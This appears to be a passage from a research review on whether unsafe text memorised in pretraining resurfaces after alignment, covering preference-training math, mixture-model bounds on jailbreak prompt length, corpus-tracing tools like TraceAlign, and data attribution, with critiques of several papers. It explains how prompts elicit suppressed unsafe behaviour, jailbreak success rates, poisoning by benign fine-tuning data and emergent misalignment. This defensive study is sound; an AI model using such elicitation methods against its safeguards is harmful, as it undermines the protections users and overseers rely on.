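Theory gives good reasons to expect that unsafe behaviour can still be elicited after alignment training, and some reason to expect that behaviour that was common before alignment will stay more common afterwards. It does not yet connect either expectation to how many times a text occurs in the corpus. Most of the mathematical models take the likelihood of a behaviour in a trained model as given.

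### The optimum of preference training

Preference training usually rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same model just before this stage. For a request x and response y, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the objective as:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from π.

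To find the best possible π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every response:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β = constant

Rearranging this gives the solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore rescales the reference model's probabilities and, as long as the rewards are finite, never turns a non-zero probability into zero.

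Suppose that every safe response earns 10β more reward than every unsafe one. The optimum then divides the odds of an unsafe response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model gives an unsafe response 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If it does so half the time, the probability falls to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is nine times as high. A user would need about 140,000 samples for an even chance of seeing an unsafe response in the first case and about 15,000 in the second.

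This is the best theoretical support for the dose claim. If repetition makes a passage more probable in the reference model, and the rewards are equal, the passage stays proportionally more probable after training. But the advantage is easy to cancel, since an extra penalty of 2.2β on the more common response would make the two equally probable. The reference model has also usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the pretraining corpus affects the result only through what survived that stage.

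The fact that the probability never reaches zero is less significant, because a language model with random weights also gives every sequence of tokens some probability. If it sampled uniformly from 100,000 tokens, any particular 50-token passage would have a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. A behaviour can therefore be removed without its probability reaching zero.

### Why real training need not reach the optimum

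The training objective hardly depends on the probabilities of rare responses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a model π's shortfall from the best possible score as β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal model. If the reference model gives unsafe responses half the time, it starts 4.3β below the best score. A trained model that gives them ten times as often as the optimum would be only 0.0006β below it. Training can therefore achieve more than 99.9% of the possible improvement and still leave an unsafe response ten times too likely. It could also make the response far rarer than the optimum with almost no loss in score. The formula for the optimum is therefore least reliable as a guide to trained models at the small probabilities that matter for reactivation.

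The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each request separately and freely. In a real model, the same weights determine all of these probabilities, and training covers only some requests. The formula applies to unfamiliar wordings too, but nothing in training forces the model to follow it there.

Gradient descent also biases training towards the tokens that start a refusal, which receive most of the weight updates. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses the start of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model that has started a refusal already tends to continue it, so the later tokens contribute little to the training signal. This would explain why Qi and colleagues found the largest changes at the beginning of responses.

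Proportional rescaling does not hold for every alignment method either. The simplest alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. With n = 4, the output is unsafe only if all four responses are. An unsafe probability of 0.1 becomes 0.0001, and 0.5 becomes 0.0625. The second probability was 5 times the first and is now 625 times as large, so the effect of earlier frequency depends heavily on the alignment method.

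### A model with an unsafe component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask how long a prompt has to be to bring out behaviour that alignment has made rare. They describe a model as a mixture of two text generators:

P(text) = w × P_unsafe(text) + (1 − w) × P_safe(text)

The weight w is the share of the unsafe component before the model receives a prompt. A prompt then changes the balance according to Bayes' rule:

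odds of the unsafe component = w/(1 − w) × P_unsafe(prompt)/P_safe(prompt)

A prompt that reads like something the unsafe component would write makes the model more likely to continue as that component. We can measure this evidence in nats (units of natural logarithm), which add up across successive sentences. If the component's prior weight w is 10⁻⁴, the prompt has to supply about 9.2 nats to reach even odds. If w is ten times larger, it has to supply 6.9, only 2.3 fewer.

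The theorem needs some further assumptions. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the unsafe component's average score is at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Each new sentence drawn from the unsafe component also supplies more than d nats of evidence on average, however much text came before it. Under these assumptions, some prompt of the following length brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ:

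length in sentences = (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4) / d

With w = 10⁻⁴, ε = 0.1 and d = 5, the upper bound on the adversarial prompt length needed is about 2.6 sentences. Shorter prompts may also work. The theorem concerns the length of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether longer memorised spans are more likely to return.

Frequency makes little difference to this bound. Wolf and colleagues estimate that d lies between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they tested. At those values, a tenfold increase in the unsafe weight shortens the prompt by between an eighth of a sentence and half a sentence, and even a thousandfold increase shortens it by less than a sentence and a half.

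However, frequency matters a great deal when the prompt is fixed. A prompt that supplies 5 nats gives the unsafe component a probability of 1.5% if w is 10⁻⁴ and 13% if w is 10⁻³. An experimenter who sends the same requests to two models could therefore find a large effect of frequency, while one who searches for the shortest successful prompt finds almost none.

The mixture assumption is strong because it implies that the model gives any text at least w times the probability that the unsafe component gives it. With w = 10⁻⁴, the model's total prediction error on unsafe text can exceed the component's by at most 9.2 nats, however long the text is. A model that had lost the behaviour would add extra error on every page and soon pass that limit. The theorem therefore assumes that the model retains the behaviour and derives from this that the behaviour can be accessed, so it cannot be evidence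 that alignment training leaves the behaviour intact.

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For the unsafe component, they fine-tuned Llama-2 13B chat on statements that express disagreeable attitudes. When they prompted the original chat model with text from this stand-in, the original model's predictions moved towards those of the stand-in, and its behaviour worsened over about three sentences, roughly as predicted from the fitted values.

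The experiments fit together less well than their individual results suggest. In the experiment that estimated d, the same chat model served as the safe component, and its predictions stayed about 20 nats or more from the stand-in's as the text grew longer. In the prompting experiment, the difference between the same two models almost disappeared. The sentences in that experiment ended with the marker that closes a user's turn, which may explain the small difference, but the theory does not account for such an effect of format.

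Wolf and colleagues also repeated the prompting test on the base model and found that d was about a fifth as large as in the aligned model. They therefore conjecture that alignment may make unsafe behaviour rarer (lower w) but easier to pick out with a prompt (higher d). If alignment cut w from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ and raised d from 4 to 20, the prompt needed for even odds of unsafe behaviour would shorten slightly, from 1.15 sentences to 0.9.

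A better test of the Bayesian idea uses a behaviour that the experimenters know they have suppressed. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used supervised fine-tuning or DPO to suppress a capability in small models trained on artificial data, then tried to bring it back by putting examples of it in the prompt. They report that their formula accurately predicted when the capability would return. The formula includes a prior probability for each task, much like w, but they estimate it from the model's behaviour, not from the task's frequency in pretraining. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which extends the idea to models that also process images, likewise treats the prior of the harmful mode as a parameter.

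### Counting harmful answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) give the content of the corpus a more explicit role in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to bake a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, so rewording the query changes only the probabilities of those answers.

Their first theorem concerns pretraining. Let s be the share of prompts in the corpus whose concept is harmful, and measure the model's error on a prompt by the distance between its distribution of answers and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With high probability,

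average error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + allowance for limited data) / s

This follows mostly from how averages work. Harmful prompts make up a share s of the total, so their average error cannot be more than 1/s times the overall average. If the quantity in brackets is 0.02 and s is 10%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, and the model has learned to imitate harmful text quite well. If s is 1%, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. So when the share of harmful text is small, the bound no longer guarantees that the model imitates it, though the model may still do so. The share also doesn't distinguish between a thousand copies of one harmful text and a thousand different texts.

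The second theorem, about jailbreaking after alignment, does depend on that distinction. Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers remain among the model's possible outputs, and that an adversary can shift the distribution of answers by up to a fixed distance by changing the query. They count a model as jailbroken when its harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. Suppose that h of the n possible answers are harmful. If one picked a distribution over the answers completely at random, the chance that it would reach the threshold is approximately

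Φ( (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 possible answers and a threshold of 1%, the chance is about 38% if 10 answers are harmful and 99.8% if 20 are. The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the probability of a successful jailbreak, and the bound rises with the adversary's reach.

h counts different answers, so a thousand copies of one harmful text add one to it, while a thousand paraphrases add a thousand. Under this theory, a model becomes more vulnerable when the harmful text is more varied, not when the same text is repeated.

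Su and colleagues call the second theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is too strong. Its bound is useful only if the aligned models are not concentrated in a very safe region, and the purpose of alignment is to put them there. In the example with 20 harmful answers, giving one stock refusal a probability of just 1% confines a model to about one in 23,000 of the possible distributions. For models confined to such a small region, the bound can easily fall to zero, and it then guarantees nothing. Like the mixture model, the theorem also assumes retention, meaning that alignment leaves the harmful answers available.

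Based on the formula for the optimum, they propose comparing the model in training, for harmful requests, with the reference model's response to a safer version of the request. If the safer version lowered the reference model's unsafe probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the unsafe probability at the optimum in the earlier example would fall from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

They tested the change with DPO on an open model. Across eleven ways of making the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%. On 100 requests from AdvBench, another benchmark, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. These moderate improvements support the view that the reference model limits what preference training achieves. The experiment doesn't test either theorem, because it did not vary how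 much harmful text the corpus contained or how many forms that text took. It also used greedy decoding for evaluation, while the theory concerns answers that keep some small probability.

### The pull of a large corpus

Another theory concerns the size of the pretraining corpus. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return towards their pretraining behaviour after alignment. They treat a model as a text compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

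Ji and colleagues present a theorem about a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller third set that stands for later fine-tuning. If the pretraining set is k times the size of the alignment set, adding a little of the third set changes how well the model compresses the alignment data about k times as fast as it changes how well the model compresses the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining set were a million times larger than the alignment set, further training would damage alignment about a million times faster than it would damage what the model learned in pretraining.

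The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data together and that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. In practice, developers align a model after pretraining, which gives the alignment examples far more influence than their number suggests. If the alignment data were a millionth of a single training mixture, they would hardly affect the model's behaviour, so the model would have little alignment to lose.

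The printed proof also contains two mistakes. The paper defines its measure so that it rises when compression improves, but interprets a rise as deterioration. The calculation for the pretraining data also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Correcting both mistakes leaves the factor of k but changes the conclusion. Adding the third set now makes the pretraining data slightly harder to compress and the alignment data slightly easier. This is reasonable within the model because the mixture is almost entirely pretraining text, so adding unrelated text makes the predictions a little less specialised, which helps with any text that the pretraining data predicts badly. The theorem therefore does not show that further training undoes alignment, so the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

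In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on responses from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier responses produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. They interpret this as resistance to alignment. But the earlier versions may write more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn. Measuring the loss before training as well as after would help separate the two explanations.

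The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. Models fine-tuned on more examples in the first stage began the second with better scores, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial deterioration was also faster in larger models, and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, with more pretraining.

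This is some evidence that more pretraining makes later changes easier to reverse. The experimenters varied the total amount of pretraining, not how often unsafe text occurred, so the result is not evidence about unsafe text in particular. They also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with negative examples first and then positive ones, and the models rebounded in that direction too. If the cause were a pull towards bad behaviour learned in pretraining, it should not work equally well towards good behaviour. Perhaps the first round of fine-tuning teaches the model the task's format, so it learns the opposite behaviour more efficiently in the second.

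Luo and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning made French harder to relearn, which also seems to conflict with the prediction that more thoroughly aligned models rebound faster, although the two experiments may differ in how far the fine-tuning went. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* argues that elasticity doesn't explain all of the variation, because models with the same alignment score behaved differently in later training if they had reached that score through different amounts of alignment. It attributes part of the rebound to narrow alignment data and recommends more varied examples. Developers could change the variety of examples more easily than the size of the pretraining corpus.

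### From repetition to an unsafe weight

None of these models by itself derives the weight of the unsafe component from a repetition count or a span length. Wolf and colleagues come closest by suggesting that the components of a mixture could correspond to different sources of training data. A source that supplied 1% of the corpus might then have a weight of 1%. However, this is an illustration, and it describes the model before alignment, while the theorem uses the weight that remains after alignment.

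A theory that predicts reactivation from repetition would need to specify how the number of copies affects a passage's probability in the base model, how alignment changes that probability, and how a new prompt changes it again. Researchers have measured the first effect for harmless text. The formula for the optimum could supply the second if training reached that optimum. But the theory would then describe only a particular passage, while the weight in the mixture model applies to a whole way of behaving. Thousands of unrelated texts may contribute to that weight.

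Repetition could also act through the prompt, a possibility these theories leave out. Suppose a user quotes the first 50 tokens of an unsafe text. If the unsafe component has memorised them and gives each a probability of 0.99, while the safe component gives each 0.5, the quotation supplies about 34 nats of evidence for the unsafe component. By comparison, a tenfold increase in that component's weight would reduce the evidence needed by only 2.3 nats. But both components describe a single set of model parameters, and if the safe one has memorised the text equally well, the quotation supplies no evidence. Measuring the difference between them would require known unsafe passages with known repetition counts.

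More recent theory has begun to connect the composition of a corpus to what a model learns. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction gives a model the same coverage of tasks as its training corpus, and that this coverage determines how well later training can work. This is the kind of link needed to relate frequency to reactivation, but the paper's main theorem is about how coverage generalises. It does not show how the number of copies of a passage affects the weight a model gives to unsafe behaviour.

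*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a more specific account, in which a model learns a set of facts only when their frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold. A model has limited capacity, which is best used where it most reduces total prediction error. If a unit of capacity would reduce the error on a set of biographies by 1, or the error on ordinary web text by 0.001, learning the biographies is worthwhile only when they make up more than about a thousandth of the data. The threshold is lower for larger models.

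If dangerous knowledge followed the same pattern, doubling the number of copies could make no difference well below the threshold and a large difference near it. A weight proportional to the number of copies would not capture this. The paper also recommends rewriting knowledge in more compact forms to help a model learn it, so even for plain facts, learning depends on more than the number of occurrences. But its results concern knowledge, and a disposition such as rudeness may not compete for capacity in the same way.

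How pretraining presents its data may also matter. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models from two pretraining curricula, "balanced" and "imbalanced", after fine-tuning on aligned examples. Both almost never produced misaligned text on their own, but under prompts designed to elicit it, the models from the balanced curriculum gave it a higher probability. Models that behave similarly in ordinary use can therefore have different unsafe weights, and a theory that started from the aligned model's visible behaviour would miss the difference.

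Chang and colleagues found that which prompts break a model depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on the choice of data, so even a good formula based on the corpus alone could not predict the effect of a given wording. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) and *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) use ideas from physics to describe how the chance of a jailbreak grows with the number of attempts, but their parameters describe prompts and outputs, not the corpus. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) scores individual training spans with an index that gives extra weight to rare ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that frequent text is more likely to return.

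## Can unsafe outputs be traced to memorised spans?

If a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search all of it for the words in the model's output. They nearly always find matches, because even harmless outputs share phrases with the training text. A match alone therefore doesn't show that the model memorised a passage, or that the passage caused the output. TraceAlign, built to trace unsafe outputs to memorised spans, doesn't solve this problem. It also discards the spans that repeat most, so it cannot test whether repeated text is more likely to reappear in outputs.

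### Searching trillions of tokens

The search relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Take "to be or not to be", counting each word as one token. It has six suffixes, each starting at a different word and running to the end:

| Row | Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
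| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The array stores only the starting positions. All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows. "To be" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice, at words 5 and 1. To find those rows, the program checks the middle row, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

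The same search finds the longest match. If a model writes "to be happy", the phrase is not in the text, but it would fall between rows 5 and 6. The longest match must be with one of those two rows. Both begin with "to be", so it is two words long.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an aligned model whose 3.2 billion training documents are public. The tool finds the longest match starting at each word of a response, ignoring matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match. It then selects the most distinctive matches, which are those with the lowest product of token frequencies in the corpus, and shows up to ten documents for each. This measure favours long matches with unusual words. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

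### Harmless outputs match too

Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 98 conversations from their institute's use of the models, and it found documents for every one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated only 63.3% of the top-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five as relevant to the conversation. The rest presumably matched because they used the same phrases. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response.

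The rarity of a matching span is also weak evidence that the model memorised it, because longer phrases have fewer copies and the longest match is therefore usually rare. "At the end of the day" is common on the web, while "at the end of the day the baker sighed" might occur once. A model could easily write the second phrase without having memorised the page it appears on. Most of the longest matches that OLMoTrace finds occur no more than ten times in its 4.6 trillion tokens.

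Barmina and colleagues rarely found 50-token matches after everyday prompts, so a match of that length in an unsafe answer would be worth investigating, but an eight-token match would not.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a similar search on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Overlap with the training text was low in every language tested. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's share may be small because decisions are presumably only a few words long, rather than because the model is less likely to copy them than its reasoning.

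Exact search can also miss text that a model has copied. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many other documents. Paraphrase defeats exact search in the same way, just as it defeats filters against verbatim copying.

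### How TraceAlign works

TraceAlign is the system that Das and colleagues present in *TRACE*. They argue that when an aligned model gives an unsafe answer, it is often reproducing text memorised in pretraining. They call such failures "alignment drift". To find the sources, they built a suffix array over 1.3 billion tokens of pretraining text that they classed as unsafe. They score each match between a response and this index with a Belief Conflict Index:

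BCI(s) = −Σ log P_train(t)

The sum runs over the tokens t in the matched span s, and P_train(t) is the token's share of the pretraining corpus. If "flour" makes up one token in 10,000, it adds 9.2 to the score. A total above 20 counts as high risk. Apart from the logarithm and the minus sign, the score is the same quantity OLMoTrace uses to choose which spans to display.

TraceAlign uses the score in three defences:

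- TraceShield checks a finished response and replaces it with a refusal if any matched span scores above 20.
- Contrastive Belief Deconfliction (CBD) adds a penalty to DPO for training examples that contain high-scoring spans.
- Prov-Decode works while the model is writing. It extends several likely continuations at once and penalises any token that would complete a high-scoring span.

Das and colleagues tested the defences on 5,200 prompts written to get round safeguards in five areas, including fraud and hate speech. The table shows their results for OLMo 2 32B Instruct.

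| Defence | Unsafe outputs | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | – |
| TraceShield | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| CBD | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Prov-Decode | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| TraceShield and CBD | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| CBD and Prov-Decode | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TraceShield and Prov-Decode | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| All three | 6.2% | 2.7% |

A fall from 41.8% to 6.2% would be valuable whatever the explanation, but it would not show that the unsafe outputs were memorised. TraceShield may work by detecting dangerous subjects rather than memorised text. For example, a response that shares several phrases with a baking forum is probably about baking, whether or not the model has memorised the forum.

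One way to test whether the filter relies on memorisation would be to replace the index with documents on the same subjects written after the model was trained. If the filter worked just as well, its success would not depend on memorisation. The results for Llama 2 raise the same doubt, because Meta has not published that model's pretraining corpus and nobody outside the company can confirm that it includes the indexed text.

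### What the score measures

Das and colleagues describe the index as a measure of conflict between a span and the model's safety policy, but the formula has no term for the policy or for harm. The score depends only on how many words the span has and how common each one is. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of English text, "of" 2.5%, "at" 0.5%, "day" 0.05% and "end" 0.03%, then "At the end of the day" scores about 31, well above the threshold for high risk.

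A threshold of 20 is very low for a score of this kind. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus would score 23, and seven tokens as common as "the" would score 21. The threshold therefore mainly sets a minimum length, and almost any match of seven or more tokens will meet it.

Chance alone could produce matches at this level. Imagine filling the index with 1.3 billion tokens drawn at random according to their frequencies. The expected number of copies of a particular span would be:

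expected copies = 1.3 billion × e^(−BCI)

This is about 2.7 for a score of 20. Real text is far more repetitive than random text, so the index will also contain ordinary phrases with much higher scores.

TraceShield refused only 2.1% of safe prompts, which is surprising because most harmless responses of a few paragraphs should contain a seven-token run that also appears in 1.3 billion tokens of English. Perhaps the safe prompts got very short answers, or the program applied conditions that the paper doesn't describe.

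The score in the main worked example is also wrong. The example lists eight token probabilities: 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02, 0.003, 0.01, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ twice. Das and colleagues give the score as 57.5, but it is 64.1 in natural logarithms and 27.8 in base 10. This span exceeds the threshold in either base, but the choice of base matters for others. In base 10, five tokens of 1% frequency would score only 10 and pass the filter.

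An appendix defines the index differently, as the KL divergence between the model's "drifted" and "aligned" beliefs, and treats 2.91 as high. On the main scale, the word "the" alone scores slightly more than that, at 3.0.

### Frequency and length in the theory

The bound that *TRACE* offers for the dose claim reads:

Pr[drift(q)] ≤ f(M(q), ℓ, τ)

M(q) is the frequency of the match, ℓ is its length and τ is the threshold. Das and colleagues never specify f. If f always equals 1, the inequality is true of every model, because no probability exceeds 1. Without a definition of f, we can't determine from the bound whether risk rises or falls with frequency.

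The appendices contain two more formulas, but neither fills the gap. One estimates the probability of drift by multiplying the probability of each kind of match by its BCI and adding up the results. This can give a value above 1, which is impossible for a probability. For example, a 10% chance of a match with a BCI of 57.5 would give a result of at least 5.75.

The other formula makes the likelihood of a match with frequency f proportional to f times the share of distinct spans that have that frequency. This is correct for a randomly chosen place in a text. If half of the distinct spans occur once and half occur nine times, a random occurrence has a 90% chance of being a repeated span. But the calculation describes only the corpus, so it would give the same answer for a model that had memorised nothing or one that refused every request.

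Longer spans nearly always score higher, but only because the formula sums over tokens. Their high scores are therefore not evidence that they are more likely to return. Das and colleagues also define a version that divides by length, but the standard threshold of 20 applies to the undivided score.

The system treats frequency in a way that conflicts with the hypothesis. BCI uses the frequencies of single tokens, so a sentence that occurs once gets the same score as one with the same words that occurs a thousand times. The system then discards any span that occurs more than three times in the unsafe index, and treats a single occurrence as strong evidence of memorisation. In the repetition experiments, however, models memorised text with many copies far more often than text with one.

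The filter makes more sense as a way to identify sources. If a phrase occurs in only one document, a tester knows which document to read, whereas a stock phrase could have come from many. Das and colleagues report that the filter cut noisy matches by 62% and improved the precision of tracing by 18%. But they acknowledge that nobody has verified which spans caused which outputs, so it is unclear what they measured precision against. An early version of OLMoTrace discarded matches with more than ten copies. Liu and colleagues removed that limit because many pretraining documents have more than ten copies and they worried the results would be incomplete.

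Das and colleagues also count copies only in the unsafe index, which holds 1.3 billion tokens, while OLMo 2's full training data is about 3,500 times larger. A span with two copies in the index could have thousands elsewhere. To test the dose claim, they would have to count copies in the full corpus and report how often spans with different counts return. The paper doesn't break down return rates by repetition count or by span length.

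### A benchmark of traceable failures

The choice of test prompts creates a further problem. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 2,500 prompts from public safety datasets to disguise their purpose, which produced more than 8,000 candidates. After an automated risk check, they tried the candidates on three aligned models (OLMo 2, Llama 2 and GPT-NeoX). They kept a prompt only if all three gave an unsafe or non-refusing response containing text traceable to known risky sources.

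Das and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced a traceable match, so the benchmark cannot show how often unsafe outputs are traceable in general. They do not report how many prompts they discarded because the unsafe outputs were untraceable, which would be one of the most informative figures in the study.

The selection also makes the baseline hard to explain. Of roughly 8,000 candidate prompts, 5,200 (about 65%) were kept because they made all three models fail. Yet the same models gave unsafe outputs to these prompts only 41% to 44% of the time. Differences in decoding could explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that selection counted a harmless answer as a failure if it was not a refusal, while the final test did not count it as unsafe.

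Other figures are inconsistent. A comparison of training methods gives the DPO model a refusal rate of 74.9% and an unsafe rate of 41.8%. A refusal is not an unsafe output, so a model that refuses 74.9% of prompts can give unsafe answers to at most 25.1%. The two rates also sum to more than 100% for the other two methods in the comparison. The refusal rates may come from a different set of prompts, though the paper does not mention one.

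Das and colleagues also do not explain how they identified the unsafe completions that their drift rate counts. If they relied even partly on matches with the index, a defence that removes such matches would lower the drift rate almost by definition.

### A penalty that cannot change the model

The CBD penalty has a more basic fault. As written, it is:

penalty = max(0, BCI(s) − 20)

Here s is the main matched span in the preferred answer of a training pair. The preferred answer is fixed text and P_train comes from counts in a fixed corpus, so the penalty does not depend on the model's weights and stays constant during training. Adding a constant raises the reported loss but does not change its gradient, so training with this penalty is identical to ordinary DPO.

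Yet Das and colleagues report that CBD cut unsafe outputs from 41.8% to 16.1%. If the figures are right, either their program must have differed from the printed formula or the training data must have differed. For example, a program that multiplied the penalty by the model's probability of writing the span would have a useful gradient.

The training data is another possible explanation. According to the paper, the training pairs were built from the benchmark, each with a preferred harmless answer and a rejected unsafe one. Ordinary DPO on such pairs should teach a model to handle similar prompts safely. The example pairs also list scores for spans in the rejected answers, although the formula applies to the preferred answers.

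Adding TraceShield to Prov-Decode cut unsafe outputs from 12.4% to 7.7%, which is similarly puzzling. If Prov-Decode rules out every high-scoring span, a finished response should contain none for TraceShield to find. A weaker penalty that let some of these spans through would explain the result. Das and colleagues allow for such a penalty but do not report the strength they used.

The TraceAlign paper acknowledges several limitations. Exact matching misses reworded text, and single-token frequencies give high scores to rare but harmless phrases. TraceAlign also cannot distinguish text learned in pretraining from text learned in alignment training, although the hypothesis concerns only pretraining text. Most importantly, the paper concedes that no one has checked whether the matched spans caused the outputs. Without that evidence, TraceAlign is at best a filter for phrases found in unsafe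 documents.

An independent test would need the same index and prompts. Das and colleagues link to an anonymised code repository and promise to release both on publication.

### Tracing without matching words

Other methods look for training examples that have a similar effect on the model, so they don't need shared wording. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues record the model's activations at the end of each example's prompt, which summarise the request. They also calculate gradients, which show how the activations at the start of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. They join the two lists of numbers into a signature, then rank training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the unsafe output.

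The test used three aligned models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 250 of which were harmful. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses to held-out requests from 11.4% or less to at least 99%. Each method was then scored on the share of harmful examples among the 250 training examples it ranked highest for each harmful output. A random ranking would average 5%. The new method scored 97% to 99%, and the best competing method scored 24% to 29%.

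The method also worked on factual errors. In one test, Li and colleagues trained models on 900 ordinary examples and 100 that replaced silver with the symbol for sodium. The method could pick out both the faulty examples and the mistaken word within them.

These results show that the method can find the planted group, which is easier than finding the cause of a particular output. Any harmful example counts as a success for any harmful output, even if it affected that output no more than the other 249 did. A classifier that only separated harmful examples from harmless ones would also score well. Li and colleagues did not run the stronger test of removing the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

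The examples that make a model stop refusing are also not necessarily the source of what it then writes. The 250 harmful examples could not have contained answers to all of the held-out requests, so much of the content must have come from earlier training, most likely pretraining. The content was not traced in this experiment.

Li and colleagues regard extending the method to pretraining data as a substantial engineering challenge, but the storage and computing time may be manageable. At the 14 kilobytes per example they report, signatures for OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 44 terabytes, close to the 40 terabytes of disk that OLMoTrace uses. At the speed they report for short examples, computing the signatures would take roughly 25 years on one graphics processor, or nine days on a thousand. Web pages are usually longer, so the computation would take longer than this.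 A harder problem is that the signature depends on where a prompt ends and a response begins, and most web pages have no such boundary.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested removal on fine-tuning data rather than pretraining text. They estimated how each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, would change a model's weights. They removed the 20% of examples whose estimated effects most resembled those of unsafe responses, then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack that searches for text to add to a request succeeded up to 22% less often against these models than against models trained on the full dataset. Removing examples chosen by a language-model judge worked less well.

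The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems, and ordinary coding tasks. A search for words shared with an unsafe output would probably not find any of them. Reddy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples selected by their gradients raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Text can therefore make a model less safe even if it contains nothing unsafe to memorise.

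Gradient tracing can also be unreliable for some behaviours. Reddy and colleagues applied it to models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of secure and insecure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to non-coding questions. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example had an 86.5% chance of matching the harmful answers more closely than a random secure one. In a Qwen model, the chance was only 60.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

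Reddy and colleagues cite work by Vetter and colleagues (2026) that linked internal features associated with this kind of misalignment to particular pretraining documents. It seemed to matter whether the documents had a question-and-answer structure or phrasing typical of a language model. If that is right, a document's form may influence a model's later behaviour even if the model cannot recite any of it.

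## Does more unsafe text in pretraining make a model easier to break?

More unsafe text in pretraining does not reliably make an aligned model easier to break. In one experiment, models pretrained on more abuse became less abusive after alignment. In another, 100 million tokens of harmful dialogue caused no consistent rise in unsafe answers. Other planted behaviours survived alignment training, including a harmful command that the model reproduced word for word, but the training had probably not targeted them. The choice of corpus affects how often a model breaks, but nobody has shown that the amount of unsafe text is the reason.

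### Twenty-five corpora and 150 models

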